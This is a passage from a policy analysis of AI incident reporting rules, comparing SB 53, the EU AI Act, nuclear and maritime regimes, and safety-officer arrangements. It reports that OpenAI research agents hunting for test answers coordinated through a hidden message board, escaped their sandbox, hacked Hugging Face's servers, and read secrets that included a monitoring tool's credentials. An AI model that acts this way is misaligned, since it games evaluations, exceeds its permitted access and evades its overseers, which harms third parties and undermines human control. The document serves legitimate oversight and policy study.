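**The behavior must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.** This exclusion applies only to the fourth category, and only to tests meant to provoke that particular behavior. ExploitGym measures whether an agent can break into an assigned piece of software. Arnold and Llerena thought this element was arguably met, because nobody had designed the test to see whether agents would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion as covering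 the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, which is broader than the law's wording supports.

The facts published in August strengthen Arnold and Llerena's reading. The agents' message board began in May during training, when no evaluation was involved.

Arnold and Llerena considered **materially increased catastrophic risk** the hardest element to satisfy. Most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible damage somewhat, and an incident with limited financial harm is far less severe than one with mass casualties.

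The break-in looked worse by the end of August. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. At OpenAI they read 956 stored secrets, including the credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot," quarantined the main model's weights and delayed its largest training runs, presumably because it had concluded that the danger was greater than it thought.

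The agents' conduct also matches two parts of the definition of catastrophic risk, since they carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But they were looking for test answers, and a lawyer for OpenAI could reasonably argue that their conduct did not demonstrate a greater risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The law also does not specify the baseline for that increase, which could be the developer's previous estimate or the risk posed by earlier models.

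On the August facts, the first two elements are probably met, and the third may or may not be. Arnold and Llerena's conclusion that the law did not clearly require a report therefore still holds, but it now depends almost entirely on the third element. The state official who said the hack fell below the threshold spoke 16 days before the reports came out, and the agency has given no public sign that it has reconsidered. California's attorney general has announced an investigation.

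A mandatory report in late July would have given the state very little information. It needs to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI had already published more than that, and according to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. A report would have been far more useful in May or June, before the break-in.

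SB 53 has a second route that could have carried such a warning. Large developers must send the emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This duty covers unreleased models and applies even if no harm has occurred. For example, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in August that its upcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattack ability and that the company had paused some internal work on the model. Reaching a threshold is not an incident under any of the four categories, but an assessment of what it meant for internal use would belong in the summary. However, the duty covers only assessments a company actually makes. Arnold and Llerena warn that tying reports to assessments with no minimum standard gives a company a reason to do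 fewer of them, or to do them less rigorously.

### European rules and unreleased models

The EU AI Act covers a wider range of harm. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health,
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights,
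- or serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay." A single death is enough to count as a serious incident. The Commission can fine companies that don't comply up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Act set August 2, 2026, as the date the Commission could begin enforcing it.

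The Act itself sets no number of days. The code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, does:

| Event | Latest time for a first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
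| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the event. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. OpenAI signed the code in 2025. Under the five-day limit, a first report about Hugging Face would have been due by July 25.

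The Next Web argues that these duties may not have applied, because they begin only when a company places a model on the market, and the model that did most of the damage was for internal research. The Act's text mostly supports this, since it applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market and excludes research, testing and development before that point.

But the argument does not cover the whole incident, because GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, reproduced one of the exploits and copied some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data into a public dataset. If OpenAI was already offering GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe, the exclusion for unreleased models would not cover that model's part in the attack. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat everything a provider develops from one large initial training run as the same model, before and after release. If the research model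 came from the same run as a released one, it might count as already on the market. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that does not show whether the two came from the same run.

OpenAI may also report more than it strictly has to, since the Commission did receive a report about the German wiki.

OpenAI had an argument for not reporting the Hugging Face break-in under either California's law or the European code. The break-in was a cyberattack with no casualties, carried out mainly by an unreleased model. California's law covers unreleased models but excludes most events in which nobody is hurt. The European code covers serious cyberattacks even without casualties, but it may not cover those by unreleased models.

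### Whose knowledge starts the clock

A deadline that runs from discovery depends on who has to make the discovery. SB 53 does not specify whether the 15 days begin when an engineer sees the event, when a manager understands it or when lawyers decide that it qualifies. If a court applied the reasoning of the Bank of New England case, which added together what different employees knew, OpenAI would have known of the message board as soon as one of its teams saw it. The choice would have made a difference of almost two months:

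| Whose knowledge counts | Date | California's deadline | New York's and Illinois's deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team that saw the message board | About May 26 | June 10 | May 29 |
| The responders who traced the alert to the test | June 27 | July 12 | June 30 |
| The responders who linked the agents to Hugging Face | July 20 | August 4 | July 23 |

These dates are hypothetical because New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, and the May observation alone would almost certainly not have met the definition. But under a broader definition, a report on June 30 would have reached a regulator 11 days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers.

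If the reporting deadline starts only when a company determines what happened, the company can delay reporting by investigating slowly. The rule General Motors faced also had this weakness. New York's law mentions a determination, but it also starts the clock when the developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. The better reading is that the earlier date applies, though a company might argue that the word "or" lets it choose the later one. That would leave the second trigger with almost no effect, because a developer almost always learns the facts before it makes a determination. Illinois avoided the problem by keeping only the reasonable-belief test, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted law includes it.

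Under that test, a company cannot keep the reporting deadline from starting by declining to draw the obvious conclusion, but it can still avoid learning the facts. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident in transcripts it already had, and no state deadline would have started during that time. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors each year. The earlier version of the bill has the auditors assess a developer's internal controls, which could include checking whether anyone looks for incidents.

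### The nuclear industry's list of events

American nuclear plants follow a different kind of rule. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its event-notification rule, 10 CFR 50.72, after the accident at Three Mile Island. The rule lists specific events and gives a deadline in hours for each. The table shows some of the entries as they stood in 2025, with a rough AI equivalent for each:

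| Event at a nuclear plant | Deadline | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| The plant declares an emergency under its emergency plan | 1 hour | A developer declares its most serious level of incident |
| Emergency cooling water enters the reactor in response to a genuine signal, or should have | 4 hours | A monitor shuts down a test because of dangerous behavior, or should have |
| The company plans a news release, or notifies another agency, about an event affecting health and safety | 4 hours | The same |
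| Staff find a condition that could have stopped a vital safety system from working | 8 hours | Staff find a safety filter switched off |

None of these entries requires the operator to judge whether the event shows an increased risk of catastrophe. The plant must report that emergency cooling started even if everything then worked perfectly. The last entry would cover something like Anthropic's missing filters, which no American AI law covers.

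The NRC's deadlines also leave less room for delay. The four-hour and eight-hour limits generally run from the event. Plants must also send a fuller written report within 60 days of discovery. Under the NRC's guidance, if a technician sees a problem and a supervisor reviews it only later, the 60 days start when the technician saw it. The same rule would start OpenAI's reporting period in late May.

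A list like this would have covered the near miss at Davis-Besse in 1977, because the emergency cooling came on. But it might not have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island, since the NRC failed to warn the plants even after one of its own officials pointed out the hazard. Reports help only if someone at the agency studies them and passes on what matters. Arnold and Llerena similarly say that states often lack the staff and expertise to deal with threats to national security. New York can share developers' internal-risk summaries with other government bodies. California's law provides for sharing incident reports and employees' reports, but its sharing clause does not mention those summaries.

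The list also works partly because engineers have decades of experience with reactors and know which systems must not fail. AI developers are still discovering what their models can do. A list written in 2024 could easily have included unauthorized internet access from an offline test, but probably not a message board made out of directory names. The nuclear rule has a general entry for unanalyzed plant conditions that significantly reduce safety, and an AI list would need a similar entry.

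It would also need regular updates. New York's new office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. A spokesperson for California Governor Gavin Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated." But the yearly review the law requires covers the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, not the four kinds of incident, so changing those would probably take a new law.

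### Broad and narrow triggers

The emergency services office defended the narrow definition, telling Mission Local that lawmakers did not mean SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI company. Agencies have limited staff, and AI agents break small rules constantly. For similar reasons, the nuclear industry's trade association asked the NRC in 2018 to drop the notifications required for non-emergency events. It argued that they were an unnecessary burden because inspectors stationed at the plants hear about such events anyway.

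How much work a broad rule creates depends on how long the reports are. Suppose developers report 1,000 events a year, and each report takes two working days to read and check. That is 16,000 hours, or about eight full-time staff. Now suppose that each event instead arrives as a one-paragraph notice that takes 15 minutes to read, and the agency asks for full reports on the 30 most worrying. The work falls to

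1,000 × 0.25 + 30 × 16 = 730 hours,

a little over a third of one person's year. This is close to what Arnold and Llerena recommend. They would use a wide definition for light reports and keep narrow categories for demanding ones, with slower deadlines for most events so that staff can deal with the problem first.

The calculation holds only if the agency can pick the right 30 after reading one paragraph about each. Short summaries tend to leave out caveats, as happened within a morning to the analysis of Columbia's foam strike. An agency would need the power to demand transcripts and other records, a power Arnold and Llerena also propose.

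A broad rule could also lead companies to report defensively. A company that fears a fine for not reporting may report everything in vague terms, which makes serious cases harder to find, and a company that fears lawsuits may keep fewer written records. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but it lacks the Defense Department's assurance that a report is not by itself evidence of poor security. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymize some reports, so that a developer that looks hard for problems does not suffer for finding them.

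The evidence from these cases favors requiring short reports on a broad range of incidents. Acting on earlier warning signs could have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but those signs appeared weeks before it and had harmed nobody outside OpenAI. If companies have to report only mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, their reports will mostly cover events already in the news.

### Proposals for shared definitions

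Lawmakers could have used a broader definition but chose not to. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and critical failures of the model's controls. The first version of New York's RAISE Act had similar categories. The final version, signed in March 2026, brought key definitions into line with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. He is probably right, but the bill also required a demonstrable increase in the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument about scale.

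Arnold and Llerena would require reports of whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks. They suggest unexpected behavior, signs of advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. They would include theft of a model and loss of control even when nobody is harmed.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, proposed common definitions in 2024. An "AI incident" is an event that leads to harm, and an "AI hazard" is one that could plausibly lead to harm. The message board and the missing filters would both be hazards. The definitions have no legal force, but a law could use them to require full reports of incidents and short notices of hazards.

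OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's August article *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. New requirements would apply to its competitors too, so the request may reflect commercial interest as well as concern about safety.

The state laws already allow for a shared federal definition, since each lets developers follow a federal reporting rule instead if the state's agency finds that rule at least roughly as strict. Illinois also requires the federal rule to include independent audits. A weaker federal law could avoid those conditions only by overriding the state laws, as both drafts in Congress would.

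People will learn little from official counts of AI incidents until the definitions change. From January 1, 2027, California's emergency services office must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. Under the current definitions, the first summary could correctly list no incidents for 2026, even though AI agents from at least three developers broke into other organizations' systems that year. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

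## Safety officers with direct access to boards and regulators

Laws like California's require companies to report but don't specify who inside the company must act. Shipping and nuclear power assigned this duty to particular people decades ago. An accountable safety officer is a named person responsible for safety who can go directly to the board or the regulator without going through line management. In the strongest version, staff must tell the officer about a danger, and the law can punish the officer for knowingly withholding it from the regulator.

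### The designated person ashore

On March 6, 1987, the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized just outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge because it had sailed with its bow doors open. Sky History's *The sinking of the Zeebrugge ferry* gives the death toll as 193. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain could not see the doors from the bridge.

Between June 1985 and October 1986, three captains asked the ferry company for a light on the bridge that would show whether the doors were closed. Managers ashore refused. A post on a mariners' forum, *The MV Herald of Free Enterprise Capsized 30 Years Ago*, quotes the managers' memos as they appeared in the report of the official inquiry, led by the judge Barry Sheen. One manager asked if captains needed an indicator to tell them "whether the deck storekeeper is awake and sober." Another wrote, "Nice but don't we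 already pay someone!"

UK P&I Club's *The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise*, an account by a ship insurer, reports that senior captains brought up the bridge lights and complained about overcrowded ships at meetings with senior managers. So the captains had some access to management, but nobody ashore had the job of pursuing such a request until someone with the power to pay for it gave a proper answer.

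The International Safety Management Code, which the UN's shipping agency adopted in 1993, created a shore-based safety role in shipping companies. The clause, quoted in the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Safety Management Manual* (2018), calls for a person or persons "having direct access to the highest level of management." AFCAN, an association of French ship captains, credits the British delegation with keeping the role in the text and interprets "highest level" to include whoever makes the financial decisions. The Code has applied to passenger ships, tankers and bulk carriers since 1998 and to most other large commercial ships since 2002.

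The designated person monitors safety on each ship, organizes audits, and checks that the company fixes problems and provides enough money and staff. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *Designated persons* adds that crew at all levels should be able to contact this person, so a deckhand does not need the captain's permission to do so.

Sollien, Jensen and Schøyen interviewed four designated persons ashore, all former captains (*Designated Person Ashore*, 2014). All four had direct access to top management and said it took their reports seriously. They would generally try to settle a problem with the technical department before bypassing it, which the researchers describe as a drastic step. Four people talking about their own employers cannot show how well the role works across the industry. But their reluctance suggests that officers with a right to bypass colleagues will seldom use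 it, because they have to keep working with them.

The Code also does not define "the highest level of management" or require that the designated person have access to the board. Sollien and colleagues point out that a managing director who wants everything to look good to the board could withhold what the designated person reports. Some companies go further than the Code. At the ferry operator Color Line, the designated person could also take a matter to the chairman.

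It is hard to tell whether the role has prevented accidents. The same researchers reviewed nine British accident investigations from 2006 to 2012. In each case, investigators had examined the company's safety system, but none of the reports specifically mentioned the designated person. The researchers also heard that ship inspectors sometimes met designated persons who barely had the recommended qualifications, although the *ISM Code* (2018) comes with guidance on training and experience.

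### The nuclear defect rule

American nuclear law makes individual executives responsible for warning the regulator. The rule, eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (10 CFR Part 21), implements a 1974 statute that covers any "individual director or responsible officer" of a firm that builds, owns, operates or supplies parts for a nuclear facility. A responsible officer is a president, vice president or other person with executive authority over the work.

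When a part or service deviates from its specification, the rule requires the company to evaluate whether the deviation could create a substantial safety hazard. If it could, the company must tell a director or responsible officer, who must then notify the NRC. The director or officer may have someone else send the notice but remains responsible for it.

Suppose that on Monday, March 2, 2026, an engineer at a supplier completes a record showing that a batch of valves contains the wrong steel. If everyone takes as long as the rule allows, the dates are:

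| Latest date | What must happen | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| May 1 | The supplier finishes its evaluation, or sends the NRC an interim report | 60 days from discovery |
| May 8 | Someone tells a director or responsible officer | 5 working days from the end of the evaluation |
| May 10 | The executive gives the NRC a first notice | 2 days from learning of the defect |
| June 7 | The executive sends a written report | 30 days from learning of the defect |

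The interim report limits how long a company can delay notice by putting off a decision, which General Motors was able to do. A company still investigating after 60 days has to tell the NRC what it is investigating and when it expects to finish. The NRC's parallel rule in Part 53 has the same 60-day and five-day limits, according to the eCFR.

Part 21 also requires a supplier that cannot work out whether a deviation is dangerous to tell its customers within five working days of realizing this, so that they can evaluate it themselves (eCFR). An outside evaluator of AI models could be in the same position if it discovered that a test had internet access but couldn't tell what the models did with it.

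But the maximum times are too long for AI incidents. If the 60 days had started when a team at OpenAI saw the agents' message board around May 26, the evaluation would have been due on July 25 and the first notice to a regulator on August 2, both well after the break-in at Hugging Face. The rule requires each step "as soon as practicable," but a company under pressure will tend to treat the maximum time as the deadline.

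The 60-day period also starts only when someone completes a document identifying the deviation, so an employee mentioning something odd in conversation does not start it. This gives companies some reason to discourage note-taking, as employees at General Motors believed the company's lawyers did.

An executive who "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify the NRC faces a personal civil penalty of up to several hundred thousand dollars for each day the violation continues. On its own, this penalty would give executives a reason to avoid learning about problems. The rule limits that incentive by also requiring the company to have procedures that get the information to the executive within five working days, and the company is in violation if those procedures fail.

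The NRC published the rule in June 1977. The next February, the engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote the warning that got lost before the accident at Three Mile Island. A personal duty to report is only useful if people recognize that they have something reportable, and this warning may have been lost because it did not look like a defect report, since it concerned the instructions given to operators rather than a faulty part.

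### Evidence from banks

Neither rule had a comparison group, so its effect is difficult to measure. The data on banks are better because banks gave their chief risk officers very different amounts of power.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large American bank holding companies, which held 78 percent of the banking system's assets in 2007. They built an index of the strength and independence of each bank's risk management from six facts:

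- whether the bank had a chief risk officer,
- whether that person was an executive officer,
- whether that person was among the bank's five highest-paid executives,
- how the person's pay compared with the chief executive's,
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance,
- and whether the committee met more often than average.

Banks' share prices fell by an average of 4.7 percent on their worst 5 percent of trading days, a measure of the risk of large losses. When a bank scored one standard deviation higher on the risk management index, this fall was 5.4 to 13.2 percent smaller, or about 4.1 to 4.4 percent. Banks that scored well before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008.

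The effect was modest and probably came more from the officer's standing than from the title. Forty percent of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994, and all of them had one by 2008, when the banking system nearly collapsed. Even in 2009, fewer than half had one among their five highest-paid executives.

Cautious banks may both take fewer risks and appoint stronger risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes any permanent difference in culture, and the association remained. They acknowledged that a bank might still become more cautious and strengthen its risk management at the same time, and that this is very hard to separate from an effect of the risk management itself. Their tests suggested that such changes in caution did not fully explain the association.

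The result is also hard to apply to safety because share prices measure how badly a bank's investments turned out, not whether a warning reached the board. The study supports giving a risk officer high rank and having an active, knowledgeable board committee, but it cannot show that a right of direct access would have the same effect without them.

### What company hotlines show

Most large American companies also have a channel that lets employees report a problem without going through their manager. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires public companies to provide one for accounting complaints. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyzed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 companies that used the same hotline provider. Companies that received more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits.

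CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) reports results from an earlier version of the study. An increase of one standard deviation in hotline use was associated with 6.9 percent fewer lawsuits over the next three years and settlements that were 20.4 percent lower in total, but not with more reports to outside regulators. These results suggest that some managers are wrong to worry that a busy hotline means a company is full of problems, or that it encourages employees to complain to the government.

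A busy hotline may partly be a sign of a well-run company, so these findings do not prove that the hotlines prevented lawsuits. More profitable companies used their hotlines more, and those with weak corporate governance used them less. The researchers controlled for related differences but could not read what employees had written.

The subjects of the reports also matter for anyone who wants to use a general hotline for safety:

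| Subject | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Discrimination, harassment and other personnel matters | 54.9% |
| Business integrity, such as bribery and false records | 15.7% |
| Misuse of company assets | 11.8% |
| Workplace safety | 8.1% |
| Accounting and finance | 0.7% |
| Unclassified | 8.7% |

A warning about a dangerous AI model would arrive through the same channel as many complaints about colleagues. The person sorting them is more likely to have a background in employment law than in machine learning, much as the analysts who screened reports at Three Mile Island had no nuclear background. This is a reason to give safety warnings a separate channel and have technically qualified people read them.

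Some hotlines don't work at all. In a field study, *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) tried companies' hotlines and found disconnected telephone lines, emails that bounced and links to the wrong web page. One person who answered did not know that the number was the company's hotline. A company can easily find such faults by sending a test report to its own hotline.

### A safety lead for teams of AI agents

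Researchers have also tested something like a safety officer on teams of AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose between them.

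A team of nine agents, one manager and eight coders, generally caught fewer cases than a single agent. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the difference was 59 percentage points. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program. They were less likely to test the whole program on real data or to try to fix a danger they saw.

The researchers then tested several team structures, including one in which the manager named one coder as safety lead. The lead was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file. Across models, the share of cases caught was about 26 percentage points higher than with the ordinary team, slightly more than the 24-point advantage of a single agent. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points and gave the most reliable results.

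In another version, any coder who noticed a safety problem had to escalate it to the manager, who would decide what to do. That did not reliably close the gap. A duty to escalate does little if nobody runs the test that would reveal the problem. The safety lead, by contrast, had a reason to look for problems as well as the power to fix them. Statistically, changes in how often agents tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it accounted for about three-quarters of the safety lead's effect.

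The five models tested were all versions of Claude, and the safety lead had an uneven effect on two of them. Used alone, it also helped inconsistently in a second task, in which agents built a news recommender. The result is direct evidence for developers that run teams of agents, but only an analogy for human organizations. Agents have no salary or career to protect, so the experiment could not test whether a safety lead would stand up to an employer.

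### Who is responsible at AI developers

The main AI developers differ in whether they name one person. They revise their safety policies often, and the table describes the versions in force in 2025:

| Developer | Who handles catastrophic risk | Route to the board in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A Safety Advisory Group recommends; the chief executive or a delegate decides | The board's Safety and Security Committee can review and reverse decisions |
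| Anthropic | A Responsible Scaling Officer | The officer must tell the board about serious breaches of the policy |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council | None described |
| Meta | Senior leaders | None described |
| xAI | "Risk owners" for particular risks | None described |

Anthropic's arrangement is the closest to an accountable safety officer. Staff could anonymously report breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, to the officer. The company also promised a way to take reports about the officer's conduct to a director. But the officer's duty to tell the board comes from company policy, so the officer faces no legal penalty for failing to do so, and the policy did not require the officer to tell a regulator.

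At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group is made up of senior staff who advise the executives. The board committee can stop a release, which gives it more formal power than anything the shipping code requires, but it depends on others to tell it what is happening. The policy lets the committee demand information from OpenAI's leaders, but the committee is unlikely to ask about something it has not heard of, such as a message board. The policy also does not clearly give the advisory group a right to go to the committee without going through those leaders.

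OpenAI also reorganized the staff who do this work. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July (relayed in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

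The two sides disagree mainly about what to call the arrangement. Separate leaders are responsible for biological and cyber risks, and according to OpenAI they report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin wrote that no single team now had the whole picture. If OpenAI's description is right, Jain does, which could be better for escalating warnings than a team with no clear head. That would depend on whether Jain can go to the board committee without the chief executive's agreement, which OpenAI did not address in its statement.

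### Whistleblower protections in California and Europe

Employees at all five companies also have some reporting routes that do not depend on company policy. California's SB 53 forbids frontier AI developers to punish certain employees for reporting a concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. This protection applies only if the employee reasonably believes that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

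Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send the employee who made the report a monthly update on the investigation, and share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company must leave that person out when it shares the report. The monthly update is useful because many employees stay quiet out of a sense that reporting is futile.

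The protections have two large gaps. First, they cover only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would qualify, but an engineer who notices something odd while repairing a server might not. Contractors do not qualify, so the people who chatted with Anthropic's models through outside vendors would have had no protection under this law. Second, the law sets a high threshold for a catastrophic risk, so an employee who saw agents leaving each other notes in May could not easily have claimed to foresee harm on that scale.

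Quarterly sharing is also slow. Depending on the company's schedule, an anonymous report filed on May 26 might not have reached OpenAI's directors until late August, six weeks after the break-in. A company could send urgent reports sooner, but the law does not require it.

European law protects more people. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees. They can report breaches anonymously to the European Commission's AI Office, which opened a channel for this in November 2025. The directive is about breaches of law, so it is similarly weak when someone sees a danger that no law covers.

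The European code of practice for general-purpose models also sets out how signatories must divide responsibility. The board or one of its committees must oversee the most serious risks. At least one executive must monitor how the company assesses and reduces them, and must not also run the research or product development that creates them. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, must give the board assurance that the system works. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these provisions, and Meta refused to sign.

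The rule about separate roles could make a practical difference at Anthropic, which in 2024 made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer. Someone that senior can easily reach the chief executive and the board, but also has a large stake in the company's research. Anthropic could comply with the code by giving the European role to another executive. An employee with a worrying observation would then need to know which of the two to tell.

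### Blame, independence and reliance on one person

People who hold these jobs worry about becoming scapegoats. All four designated persons whom Sollien and colleagues interviewed thought they could be blamed for an accident if they had been negligent. Some insurers sell policies for this risk, but two large ship insurers, Gard and Skuld, told the researchers they saw little or no demand for them. After the ship Full City spilled oil off Norway, a court sentenced the captain and the third officer, and the designated person did not feature in the case. The fear therefore seems greater than the record so far justifies, at least in shipping.

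A penalty limited to knowing failures to report, like the one in Part 21, spares officers who make honest mistakes. A rule that punished every missed report would push officers to send the regulator everything and could make good candidates refuse the job.

Capture by management is a more serious problem, because the company chooses and pays the officer and can usually dismiss them. Three years after Boeing appointed a chief safety officer, employees still doubted that the company would protect them if they spoke up. Direct access is of little use to an officer who expects to be dismissed for using it. A board could reduce this pressure by deciding the officer's appointment, pay and removal itself, and by regularly meeting the officer without other executives present. The officer would also need staff who can run their own tests, which NASA's safety staff could not do.

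Relying on one safety officer also creates a new way for warnings to get lost. If line management gets a third of warnings to the board and the officer independently gets half of them there, the board hears about two-thirds. But if staff decide that safety is now the officer's job and stop telling their managers, the board hears about only half, which is still more than line management achieved alone. Adding a deputy who separately receives every report and is as reliable as the officer would raise that to three-quarters, provided the two don't tend to miss the same warnings.

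Part 21 avoids the problem in a different way, by requiring every director and responsible officer who learns of a defect to notify the NRC, unless that person actually knows that the NRC has already received adequate notice. An executive who is told about a defect therefore cannot assume that a colleague has reported it.

If everyone has the duty, each person may leave the work to the others. Srinivasan and colleagues found that telling every agent on the team it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety was less reliable than naming one lead. The two approaches can be combined. One named officer would look for problems and receive reports, and any other executive who learned of a danger would have to notify the regulator unless the officer could show that notice had already been sent.
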